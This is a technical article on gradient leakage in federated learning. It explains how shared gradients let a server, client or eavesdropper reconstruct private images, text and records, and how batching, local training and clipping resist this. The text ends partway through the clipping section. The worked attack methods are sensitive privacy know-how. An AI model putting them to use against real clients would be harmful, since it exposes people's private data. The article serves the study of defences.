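# Defences against gradient leakage: clipping, noise, secure aggregation and batch shuffling

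## How shared gradients give away training data

Gradient leakage is the exposure of private training data through the gradients that several parties exchange when they train a machine-learning model together. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on some data changes as that parameter changes, and training uses these rates to adjust the parameters and reduce the error. The gradient is computed from the data and retains traces of it. Someone who has a gradient and a copy of the model can sometimes rebuild the original photograph or sentence, which researchers call gradient inversion, or reconstruction.

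The main defences are averaging over more examples, capping the length of each gradient (clipping), adding random noise, shuffling the examples, and using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinating server see only a sum of many contributions. Each interferes with a different step of the reconstruction and has drawbacks.

### Training without collecting the data

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. Photographs and typed text are good for training image classifiers and predictive keyboards, but people also type passwords and private messages. In federated learning, the data stays on the devices, called clients. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients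 computes an update from its own data and sends back only that update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. *SoK*, a survey of gradient inversion by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), lists Google's keyboard, healthcare and finance among the applications of federated learning.

McMahan and colleagues originally argued that an update can never contain more information than the data it came from, that it will usually contain much less, and that the server can discard it after use. They acknowledged that clients must still place some trust in the server. They also noted in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words are present, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected a sum of many gradients from a denser model to be harder to attack, but not impossible.

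What a client sends depends on which of two training schemes is in use. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k computes one gradient g_k, averaged over all its examples, and sends it. The server then updates the model parameters w by

w_new = w − η · Σ (n_k / n) · g_k

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step), n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total over the participating clients. In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client does more of the work itself. It splits its data into batches, takes a training step on each, goes through the data several times and only then sends the resulting model. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes, that makes 300 steps before anything leaves the phone. McMahan and colleagues wanted to save bandwidth, and FedAvg cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

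The federated learning scheme affects what an attacker can see. In FedSGD, the server receives an exact gradient computed at a model it knows. In FedAvg, the server can only subtract the model it sent from the model it got back. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes this as seeing the two endpoints of a hidden path.

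### One neuron and one division

The simplest leak needs no search and no guesswork. A neuron in the first layer of a network receives an input x, multiplies each component by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes on the result:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The rest of the network turns z into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ scores how wrong the prediction is. The derivative δ = ∂ℓ/∂z is the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. If a weight wᵢ rises by a tiny amount, z rises by xᵢ times that amount, so by the chain rule ∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = δ·xᵢ. If the bias b rises by a tiny amount, z rises by the same amount, so ∂ℓ/∂b = δ. The client sends both gradients, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels δ and leaves x.

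Suppose the input is three pixel brightnesses, x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and δ = −0.4. The client's weight gradients for this neuron are then (−0.08, −0.32, −0.2), and its bias gradient is −0.4. The attacker computes −0.08/−0.4 = 0.2, −0.32/−0.4 = 0.8 and −0.2/−0.4 = 0.5, which recovers the input exactly. This recovery does not depend on the label, the values of the weights, or what the later layers do with z.

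Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that an earlier collaborative training system could leak local data to its server in a similar way, and *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* credits them with the single-neuron ratio. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the result by proving that the gradient determines the input to a fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives the layer's whole input) anywhere in a network, provided the loss is sensitive to at least one of the layer's outputs. Many image classifiers end in such a layer, so an attacker can at least recover the internal summary of the image that the layer receives.

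The division is guaranteed to work only under certain conditions, and most of the defences break one of them. An appendix to *Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input?* (2026) lists the cases where the guarantee fails: δ is zero, the bias gradient is missing, the gradient has been perturbed, the gradient combines several examples, or the client sends the result of several training steps.

Suppose the batch (the set of examples whose gradients the client averages in one step) also contains x′ = (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), with δ′ = −0.1 at the same neuron. The two examples' gradients add up to weight gradients of (−0.14, −0.36, −0.21) and a bias gradient of −0.5. (Averaging instead of adding halves all four numbers, so the ratios stay the same.) Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives (0.28, 0.72, 0.42), a blend of 80% of the first input and 20% of the second.

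Blending does not reliably protect examples. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to z, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. An example whose z is negative has δ = 0 at that neuron and adds nothing to the gradient there. So if z is negative for the second example, x′, the division again returns the first example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) rebuild whole batches by recovering such isolated examples and subtracting each one, which can expose others.

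Labels can be recovered even more simply. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the gradient of a single example reveals its class in any model trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to each class's final score is the class's predicted probability, with one subtracted for the true class, so only the true class has a negative derivative. If the model assigns three classes the probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the third is correct, the derivatives are 0.1, 0.7 and −0.8. Later attacks therefore tend to treat the label as known.

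### Gradient matching

Most image networks start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and there the simple ratio does not apply. An attacker can search instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from an image of random noise and a random label. They run this dummy data through the model, compute the gradient it produces, and measure the distance between that gradient and the real one. Then they adjust the dummy data to shrink the distance, and repeat. It is ordinary training turned round: the model stays fixed and the pixels change. In general form the attacker solves

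minimise over x′: D(∇ℓ(x′, y′), g) + α·R(x′)

where g is the observed gradient, ∇ℓ(x′, y′) is the gradient of the dummy data, D is a measure of distance, R is a penalty on implausible images and α sets the weight of the penalty.

Zhu and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance for D (the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries) and no penalty. They recovered near-copies of small pictures of digits, objects and faces. They also attacked BERT, a language model, by searching over the numerical vectors that stand for words and then looking up the nearest real word. After 30 iterations, they had recovered three sentences from a conference website almost intact. These results disproved the assumption that gradients are safe to share, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights, and the image networks used smooth sigmoid functions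 instead of ReLU. The recovered batches held at most eight images.

Geiping and colleagues went after realistic networks and changed the distance. Their cost is one minus the cosine similarity,

D(g′, g) = 1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖·‖g‖)

which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. The example neuron shows the difference. Halve its weight gradient to (−0.04, −0.16, −0.1) and the Euclidean distance from the original is about 0.19, while the cosine distance is zero. Their reason for preferring direction is that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has got: a trained model makes small errors and so produces short gradients. The direction carries the information about the image.

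The comparison between the two attacks had more mixed results than its reputation suggests. Reconstructions were scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels, where higher is better. On the shallow, smooth, untrained network from the earlier work, the older Euclidean attack scored 46 dB and the newer cosine attack scored 18. On a trained ResNet, a standard deep image network closer to the models people actually train, the Euclidean attack scored only 6.9 dB and the cosine attack about 14. The cosine attack also recovered recognisable full-size photographs through a network 152 layers deep, but not consistently. Two pictures of a fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

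The penalty R brings prior knowledge about images into the search. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so total variation, the summed difference between neighbours, is small for photographs and large for static. Penalising it steers the search away from noise. In Geiping and colleagues' test it made little difference (20.1 dB with it, 20.0 without), whereas going back to the Euclidean distance lowered the result by five decibels. But that test used one image and a full gradient, and prior knowledge is more useful when the gradient does not determine the image.

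*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on clients that fine-tune a vision model by training only a small set of added parameters. The gradient is then much shorter, and many different images produce nearly the same one, including versions of the original with its patches in the wrong order. To help with this, the attack uses a generative prior, which is a network trained on similar public pictures that turns a short code into an image. The attacker searches over codes, so every candidate looks like a photograph. However, a realistic picture need not be the right one, and the attacker has to know roughly what kind of data the client holds. Du and colleagues rank attacks by this sort of assumption. They consider the model, the gradient and general facts such as smoothness readily available to a server, but they count knowledge of the data's distribution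 or the client's local training settings as a strong assumption.

### Who the attacker is

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses the updates it receives. Unless individual updates are hidden, it has each client's update separately, along with the model it sent out. Geiping and colleagues allow the server to store and analyse individual updates, but not to alter the architecture to suit the attack or send out parameters that do not represent the model in training.

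The term "honest-but-curious" is sometimes used more loosely. Badiya and colleagues apply it to a server that adds trainable parameters encoding the position of each image patch. The gradients of those parameters improve reconstruction quality by about 10 dB on one standard set of small images. They argue that clients would plausibly accept this design because it also improves the model, but the server is not honest-but-curious under the stricter definition. The meaning of a claim that a defence holds "against an honest-but-curious server" therefore depends on what the server was allowed to choose.

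A malicious server receives the same kind of message as an honest-but-curious one, but it departs from the protocol, for instance by altering the model so that the updates leak more. *TIGER* (2026) notes that this permits much stronger extraction, and that clients may be able to detect it if they can inspect the model. Researchers disagree about how realistic this threat is. Du and colleagues think the assumption goes too far for practical systems, because clients would notice, while Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call malicious participants the realistic case. How realistic it is probably depends on whether anyone on the client side checks for tampering, which phone owners generally don't do.

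Another participating client can attack as well, with a poorer view. It never receives anyone else's update. It does receive the shared model before and after each round, and Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, spell out what follows. The difference between the two models, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient G of all c clients in the round. The attacker knows its own gradient G_own and removes it:

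R = (c·G − G_own) / (c − 1)

A client can remove its own gradient from the shared average to get the average gradient of the other clients. If only two clients take part in the round, this is the other client's exact gradient, whereas with fifty it is an average of forty-nine. Zhu and colleagues observed that training without a server leaks more because participants send their gradients directly to their neighbours.

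An eavesdropper watches the network without taking part in training. If the traffic is unencrypted, it sees the model going out and the updates coming back, which is everything an honest-but-curious server sees. With ordinary transport encryption, it sees only the size and timing of messages. This makes it the easiest attacker to stop, while parties who are entitled to decrypt the traffic are harder to defend against.

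### What counts as a successful reconstruction

The common scores for image reconstructions are PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. PSNR is a logarithmic version of the average squared pixel error. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an average squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and 0.001 gives 30 dB, so higher is better. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and higher is also better. LPIPS passes the original and the reconstruction through a trained vision network and measures how differently the network responds to them, so a low score means a close reconstruction.

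LPIPS exists because pixel scores can mislead. Shifting a face three pixels to the left sharply lowers the PSNR, though anyone would still recognise the person. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from their trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one but scored about six decibels lower. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that pixel scores treat pixels as independent and so miss leaks that a viewer would find obvious.

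Text needs a stricter standard. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores from machine translation and summarisation, count overlapping runs of words. If an attacker reconstructs "the test came back positive" as "the test came back negative", three of the four word pairs match, but the result is wrong. Exact sentence recovery counts a sentence only if every token (a word or piece of a word) is right. Shrikanth and colleagues report both kinds of score, along with precision, the share of the attacker's output that was in the training data. In one setting, with four clients holding 32 short sentences each, the attack recovered 100 of 128 sentences exactly and output no false ones. Precision was lower on longer texts, at 80% when they capped sentences at 64 tokens and 67% at 96.

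Precision matters because a real attacker has to decide which candidates to believe without the original images that a researcher would use to compute LPIPS. Certified recovery lets the attacker confirm from the gradient alone that a candidate is genuine. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do this by fitting the label under which a candidate would account for the bias gradients that remain unexplained. A real training example passes this check, but a blend of several does not. Shrikanth and colleagues use a looser test. They compute the gradient a candidate sentence would have produced and check that it appears in the observed gradient at a consistent scale for at least three of the sentence's tokens. The figures of 80% and 67% show that passing this test is strong evidence but not proof.

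The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the choice of score. Suppose an attacker reconstructs a batch of 100 medical images, and 99 are unrecognisable, with an LPIPS of 0.70, but one is nearly perfect, at 0.02. The average is 0.693, compared with 0.70 if all 100 had failed, so anyone who reads only the average will conclude that the defence worked, even though the attacker has one patient's scan. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they inverted the averaged gradient of 100 small images. Most of the results were unrecognisable, but in a few the object was easy to make out, although they had expected averaging to degrade the whole batch evenly. For this reason, according to Shi and colleagues, researchers conventionally count an attack as successful if it recovers even one image from the batch. A defence evaluation should report the best reconstruction, or the share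 of examples below some LPIPS threshold, alongside the mean.

### Where the defences act

Between a client's data and the server there are several places to intervene.

| Point on the path | Defence | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| The client receives the model | Checks on its architecture and parameters | The client can refuse a model that someone has altered to leak |
| The client picks examples | Shuffling and random sampling | Outsiders cannot tell which examples are in which batch |
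| The client computes each example's gradient | Clipping | No example can contribute more than a fixed length |
| The client combines examples | Larger batches, more local steps | Contributions blend, as with the two inputs at the neuron above |
| The client sends its update | Noise from the client, secure aggregation | The server receives a blurred update, or only the sum over clients |
| The server publishes the new model | Noise from the server | Other clients and outsiders see a blurred result |

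Most deployments could easily forget to check the incoming model, since this step comes before any gradient exists. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its recommended defence pipeline. Noise appears twice in the table because where it is added determines whom it protects against. If each client adds noise before sending its update, even the server never sees a clean update. If the server adds noise after summing the updates, the model can stay more accurate for the same protection against other clients, but the server has already seen the clean updates, and the clients have to trust it to add the noise.

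## Larger batches and longer local training

Averaging over more examples is the defence that adds the least overhead, because clients already do it. Suppose the batch at the earlier neuron holds (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) with δ = −0.4 and, this time, (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) with δ = −0.1. The weight gradients add up to (−0.17, −0.33, −0.23), and dividing by the summed δ, −0.5, again gives an 80/20 mixture of the two inputs, (0.34, 0.66, 0.46).

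Infinitely many pairs of inputs could produce the mixture the attacker gets from one neuron, but a layer has many neurons, and the examples have different δ values at each. Suppose the values at a second neuron are −0.1 for the first example and −0.4 for the second. The division there gives (0.76, 0.24, 0.34), which is 20% the first input and 80% the second. An attacker who knew these proportions could solve for both inputs. For example, subtracting the second mixture from four times the first and dividing by three gives the first input, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The proportions depend on the separate δ values, which the client never sends. Batching therefore protects the data only as long as the attacker cannot work out the proportions.

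### When the batch has more unknowns than the model has parameters

A batch of B images with D values each contains B × D unknown numbers, and its gradient contains p numbers, one for each model parameter. Du and colleagues argue that if p is smaller than B × D, at least one other batch produces the same gradient. An attacker could then not tell the two batches apart from the gradient alone, even with unlimited computing power. The proof considers small changes to the data, for which the change in the gradient is approximately the change in the data multiplied by a matrix with p rows and B × D columns. A matrix with more columns than rows always turns some non-zero change into zero.

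A 128×128 colour image has 49,152 values, three per pixel. For a model with 11.7 million parameters, roughly the size of the image network ResNet-18, the limit at which a batch has as many values as the model has trainable parameters is therefore about 238 images. For 32×32 images, with 3,072 values each, the limit is about 3,800. It is much lower when clients fine-tune only a small part of a model. With 100,000 trainable parameters, it is two images at 128×128.

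The argument proves only that another batch exists, and the two batches could differ in just a few faint pixels, or in one image out of 300. If only one example activates some ReLU neuron, the division still returns that example exactly, whatever the batch size. Prior knowledge can also rule out many of the alternative batches. With text, an alternative batch has to consist of real words, which rules out nearly all of the small changes the proof relies on.

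Even a batch below the theoretical limit may be impossible to reconstruct, because many gradient entries are zero or repeat information found in others. Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be much lower.

### Gradient matching on larger batches and images

Du and colleagues tested how image resolution and batch size affect four attacks on a ResNet-18 with its default starting weights, where the client sends a single gradient (FedSGD). The first attack used gradient matching alone, the second added a smoothness penalty, the third added statistics from the network's normalisation layers, and the fourth searched over the codes of an image generator. They raised the resolution of a single image from 32×32 to 512×512, and separately raised the batch size from 1 to 100 at 32×32. The attacks worked well on single images smaller than 64×64 pixels and on batches of fewer than about 30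 images, but had difficulty beyond those sizes. The generator-based attack worked best on high-dimensional data.

Thirty images are less than 1% of the 3,800 that the counting argument would allow at that resolution. This suggests that the search failed long before the amount of information in the gradient became the limit, and that a better method might recover more from the same gradient.

Du and colleagues also counted individual leaks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, treating an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1. The pixel-based attack leaked 67% of images in batches of 5, 4% in batches of 20 and none in batches of 50. They conclude from these figures that average LPIPS is a fair summary, because the images in a batch tend to be reconstructed about equally well. The results for batches of 20 fit that conclusion poorly, since only 4% of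 the images leaked but the attack succeeded against the most vulnerable image 47.5% of the time. With batches of 100, the generator-based attack still succeeded against the most vulnerable image about 9% of the time.

A reconstruction can also look like the original at a glance but lack the private details. In Du and colleagues' tests on larger photographs, the attacks recovered the outlines of clocks but not the time they showed.

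Batch size may not be the main obstacle to gradient matching. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied image classification and object detection with an honest-but-curious server. They concluded that gradient matching is unlikely to reconstruct images in modern networks built for performance, even when the batch holds a single image.

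### Several local steps

In FedAvg, the client takes U training steps before it sends anything. If the server sends weights W₀, it gets back

W_U = W₀ − η · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{U−1})

where each g is the gradient of one step. The server can subtract and divide to get the sum of the gradients. But only g₀ comes from a model the server has seen, and the other U − 1 terms act as an error in the gradient that the attacker is trying to match.

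Du and colleagues measured the effect of longer local training with a client that used the same four CIFAR-10 images in every step. The LPIPS of the pixel-based attack rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They treat images with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In a second test, the client trained on a different batch at each step. After ten steps, the LPIPS was 0.143 when the attacker knew the client's training settings and 0.145 when it did not, so keeping the settings secret made almost no difference.

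An attacker can also imitate the client's training. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) start from the model the server sent out and random dummy images. They run the client's whole training procedure on these images, compare the resulting model with the one the client returned, and trace the difference back through every simulated step to adjust the pixels. The attacker does not know how the client ordered its images in each epoch (pass over the data), so the attack keeps a separate copy of every image for each epoch. It penalises differences between epochs in an order-independent summary, such as the average image, then matches up the copies and averages them.

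Each client in the tests held 50 images, and a reconstruction counted as successful if its peak signal-to-noise ratio was above 19 or 20 dB, depending on the dataset. On handwritten characters, after ten epochs with batches of five (100 steps), an attack that simulated the client's local training recovered 65.5% of the images, compared with 8.3% for an attack that treated the update as a single gradient.

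More local training did not always protect the client's data better. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack recovered 9% of the images after one epoch and 55% after five. Dimitrov and colleagues think extra epochs help the attacker because the client uses each image several times. Larger local batches also helped the attacker, with recovery rates after ten epochs of 12% for batches of one, 59% for batches of five and 63% for batches of ten. The client held the same 50 images in each case, so larger batches added no data to the update. They only reduced the number of steps, which made the training easier to simulate.

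The tests favoured the attacker because the networks were small and untrained, and the attacker knew the number of epochs, the batch size, the number of images and how many images each class had. When the attacker had to estimate the class counts, the attack still recovered more than 45% of the handwritten characters.

### Separating the batch with algebra

Gradient matching searches over pixels, so the search grows with both the number of images and their resolution. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and another family of attacks searches for the coefficients of these sums instead. With 20 examples in the batch, a layer of 2,000 neurons gives 2,000 weighted sums of the same 20 vectors, so the gradient matrix has a rank of at most 20.

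A standard decomposition yields 20 vectors that span the same space as the inputs. The attacker then only needs the 20 × 20 matrix that converts these vectors into the inputs. For 20 colour images of 720×720 pixels, that means finding 400 unknowns instead of 31 million, so higher resolution gives no protection here.

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) treats recovering images from a batch's gradient as a problem like separating voices at a party, where several microphones each record a different mixture of the same speakers. Independent component analysis, a classic technique for this problem, searches for combinations of the recordings whose values look least like Gaussian noise, because mixtures of independent signals look more like it than single signals do. The attack also favours smooth images and penalises duplicates. In the paper's own test, removing the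 duplicate penalty weakened the attack most, and removing the Gaussian criterion weakened it least.

One attack reconstructed 64×64 photographs from the gradients of a two-layer network. Its reconstruction error, measured by LPIPS, rose from 0.08 with batches of 8 images to 0.39 with 256, while that of gradient matching rose from 0.18 to 0.72. With 32×32 photographs, its advantage over gradient matching had disappeared by 256 images. The attack needs at least as many neurons in the layer as there are examples in the batch.

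On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the attack first recovers the inputs to the first fully connected layer and then searches for images that would produce them. The LPIPS was 0.48 for batches of 32 and 0.51 for batches of 1,024, so batch size made very little difference. Scores this high mean that many of the images were rough at best, and Du and colleagues would count all of them as failures. However, LPIPS depends on image size and on the vision network that computes it, so a threshold from one paper does not apply directly to another.

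*SPEAR* (2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can recover whole batches exactly. The attack works because, at the start of training, a ReLU neuron is inactive for about half of the examples, and those examples have δ = 0 at that neuron. For a batch of 20, the attack picks 19 neurons at random. If one example is inactive at all 19, only the other examples contribute to those neurons' gradients, and a small system of equations gives the inactive example's column in the table of proportions, apart from its scale. To check the column, the attacker uses it to compute the example's δ at every neuron in the layer. A correct column gives zeros at about half of the neurons, while a wrong one gives very few. The bias gradient then gives the scale.

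The attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 photographs at 720×720 pixels, taking 2.6 minutes per batch. But the chance that a given example is inactive at all the chosen neurons halves with each example added to the batch. *SPEAR* estimates that a batch of 16 images needs about 180,000 random draws on average. The same formula gives about 80 million for 25 images and more than 10³⁰ for 100. On a layer of 200 neurons, the attack recovered 99% of batches of 20 images but only 63% of batches of 24, because it stopped after two billion draws.

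Using gradient matching to guess which neurons are inactive shortens the search. With these guesses, the attack recovered six of ten batches of 100 small photographs on a layer of 2,000 neurons. A successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), extends the approach. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that it works on batches of up to about 65 examples for a layer of 1,000 neurons and fails at 150.

### Peeling off solved examples

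Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's own attack avoids the search for proportions. Suppose a third neuron is active only for the first of the two examples above. Dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The attacker runs this input through a copy of the model, finds the label that fits the bias gradient, and learns the example's δ at every other neuron, including the −0.4 at the first. Subtracting −0.4 × (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) from the first neuron's weight gradient leaves (−0.09, −0.01, −0.03), and subtracting −0.4 from its bias gradient leaves −0.1. Dividing these gives the second example, (0.9, 0.1, 0.3). In a larger batch, the attack repeats these steps until no neuron is active for exactly one unsolved example.

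If each neuron were active for a random half of a 100-example batch, the chance that it was active for exactly one example would be about 10⁻²⁸, too small for the attack to start. But in practice some neurons are active for almost every image and others only for unusual ones. The table shows the average share of examples that the attack recovered from one FedSGD gradient when the server followed the protocol.

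| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion-sensor records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The ImageNet results are far beyond what gradient matching achieves, but recovery collapses as the batch grows from 128 to 256 images, and for handwritten digits it collapses before 128. The safe batch size therefore depends on the data, and a client cannot know it in advance. The network under attack in these tests had random starting weights, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe it as honestly trained. It had only two layers, the first fully connected with 1,000 neurons. The attack has not been extended to FedAvg. A server that alters the model can extend recovery to batches of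 several hundred.

The average recovery rate doesn't show which examples leak. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 in successive rounds and then stalled at 61. It recovered atypical images first, often ones darker than the rest, because they activate neurons that few others do. If the same holds for medical records, patients with rare conditions would be the last to benefit from larger batches.

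### Text

Language models are more exposed than most image networks, because their structure suits the algebraic approach. They represent each token as a vector of length d, the model's hidden dimension. Attention layers begin by multiplying these vectors by weight matrices, which act as fully connected layers, so the rank of each matrix's gradient is at most the total number of tokens in the batch. If that number is smaller than d, the gradient spans only a lower-dimensional subspace. The vectors of tokens in the batch lie in this subspace, and any other vector almost certainly lies outside it.

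In *DAGER* (2024), the attacker tests each token at each position against the gradient of the first attention layer, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite and the server knows the vector for every token. This reveals which tokens the batch contains, but not which sentence each belongs to. To rebuild the sentences, the attacker uses the second attention layer. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at one position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can extend each sentence one token at a time and keep the extensions that pass the same test. Models that read in both directions need a longer search.

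The attack recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly, with ROUGE scores above 0.99. It mainly requires the total number of tokens in the batch to stay below the model's hidden dimension, so larger models leak larger batches. With a hidden dimension of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, the limit is 38 sentences of 20 tokens. A dimension of 4,096 allows 128 sequences averaging just under 32 tokens.

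Du and colleagues consider the threat to language models limited, partly because large-scale training uses very large batches, up to 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3. *DAGER* would also fail on a batch that size. But a phone that fine-tunes a model on its owner's messages has far less text.

### Why the results disagree

Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion is fragile and easy to defend against, while the algebraic attacks recover whole batches exactly. These findings disagree mostly because each group tested different things.

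| Attack | Data and network | What the client sent | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Du and colleagues) | Photographs, ResNet-18 | One gradient | About 30 small images |
| Simulated training (Dimitrov and colleagues) | Small images, small convolutional networks | A model after 10 to 500 steps | 12% of small photographs recovered after 500 steps |
| Independent components (Kariyappa and colleagues) | Photographs, fully connected layers | One gradient | Batch larger than the layer |
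| Random draws (*SPEAR*) | Images and tables, fully connected ReLU layers | One gradient, or a model after up to 80 steps | About 25 examples, or 100 with help |
| Peeling (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | Images and tables, fully connected first layer | One gradient | Between 128 and 256 photographs |
| Token testing (*DAGER*) | Text, language models | Mainly one gradient | Total tokens reach the hidden dimension |

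Du and colleagues tested only attacks that search by gradient matching. They dismiss algebraic attacks by an honest server as limited to a single image and shallow models, although their own survey lists *SPEAR*, which recovers batches of 20. Their results are good evidence about convolutional image networks, but much weaker evidence about text or about tables of records, which people often process with fully connected networks. *SPEAR* recovered batches of 16 rows from a standard table of census records with every categorical entry correct.

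Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so algebraic attacks usually recover internal summaries, which the attacker must then turn back into images. On VGG-16, *SPEAR* recovered the summaries almost perfectly for batches of 16, but the final images had an LPIPS of 0.36. Du and colleagues followed nine image networks through 100 rounds of training and found that gradient matching worked only in the early rounds. *SPEAR*, by contrast, needed fewer draws on trained networks than on untrained ones, although its success rate dipped at some points in training.

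The two bodies of evidence conflict most directly on local steps. Du and colleagues saw reconstructions fail after a handful of steps, but *SPEAR* still recovered 90% of 20-image batches after 50 steps on the full batch, and 97% after 80 steps on batches of five. Every local gradient is a mixture of the same 20 inputs, so the rank of their sum stays at 20. The weights also change little over those steps, so mostly the same neurons remain inactive. Protection against this kind of attack depends on the number of different examples used in an update, however many steps the client takes. A client that trains on 600 examples in batches of 10 should therefore be far harder to attack with *SPEAR* than one that trains repeatedly on 20.

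Keeping the batch size secret does not solve the problem either, since the rank of a clean gradient reveals the size. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) use the space that the gradient spans to guide a search for the inputs. They found that moderately overestimating the batch size generally preserved or improved the quality of the reconstruction.

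### What larger batches and longer training cost

A larger batch takes more memory, because the device has to keep the intermediate results for every example until it has computed the gradient. This can limit the batch size on a phone. To use less memory, the client can process the batch in small groups and add up their gradients before it updates the model. This gives the same gradient, and so the same protection.

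Larger batches give a client fewer model updates for about the same amount of computation. A client with 600 examples updates its model 60 times per pass over the data with batches of 10, but only once with a batch of 600. A larger learning rate makes up for part of the difference, but training becomes unstable if the rate is too high. A client that takes a single step on all its data is using FedSGD, which Dimitrov and colleagues describe as rare in practice because it needs much more communication.

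Clients with little data cannot use the defence. Someone with 20 photographs cannot form a batch of 200, and repeating the photographs does not help, because copies add no new vectors to the mixture. Du and colleagues suggest enlarging the mixture by adding public examples to the client's data, but the client then uses part of its computation on data that the server could have processed. The alternative is to combine the client's update with those of other clients before the server sees it.

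Many local steps cause client drift, in which each client's model moves towards whatever suits its own data. Suppose a model has one parameter w, and two clients with the same amount of data have errors of ½w² and 2(w − 10)². The average error is lowest at w = 8, where it is 20. If both clients train until they stop improving, the first returns 0 and the second returns 10. The server averages these to 5, where the average error is 31.25, and repeating the round gives 5 again. Drift is worse when clients hold very different data, as phone users tend to. Taking fewer local steps reduces drift, but also brings the update closer to a single gradient, which is easier to invert by gradient matching.

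## Gradient clipping

Averaging puts no limit on how much one example adds to a batch. A photograph that the model badly misjudges can have a gradient a hundred times longer than the others, and it then dominates the mixture. Clipping sets a limit. The client chooses a clipping norm C and scales any longer gradient down to that length:

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Clipping leaves a gradient shorter than C unchanged. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) traces the rule to 2012 work on networks that process sequences, where occasional huge gradients disrupted training. Only later did it become a step of DP-SGD, the private training method covered in the next section.

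### What the client clips

| What the client clips | What C limits | Proportions of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's gradient, before adding them up | One example's contribution to the batch | Change |
| The averaged gradient of a batch | The length of the average | Stay the same |
| The client's whole update | One client's contribution to the round | Stay the same |

In the previous section, the inputs (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) with δ = −0.4 and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) with δ = −0.1 blended 80/20 at the neuron. Their gradients, including the bias entry, have lengths of 0.556 and 0.138. If the client clips each gradient to C = 0.1, the first shrinks to 18% of its length and the second to 72%, so the blend becomes almost exactly 50/50. If the client clips only the sum, both shrink by the same factor and the blend stays at 80/20.

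A client can also clip each layer of the network separately, or limit each entry of the gradient individually. Limiting each entry changes the gradient's direction.

### Why the input survives

The single neuron from the first section has weight gradients of (−0.08, −0.32, −0.2) and a bias gradient of −0.4. With C = 0.1, the client multiplies all four by 0.1/0.556, or about 0.18, and sends (−0.0144, −0.0576, −0.0360) and −0.0720. The attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient as before and gets 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The scaling factor cancels in the division, so the result is the same for any C above zero.

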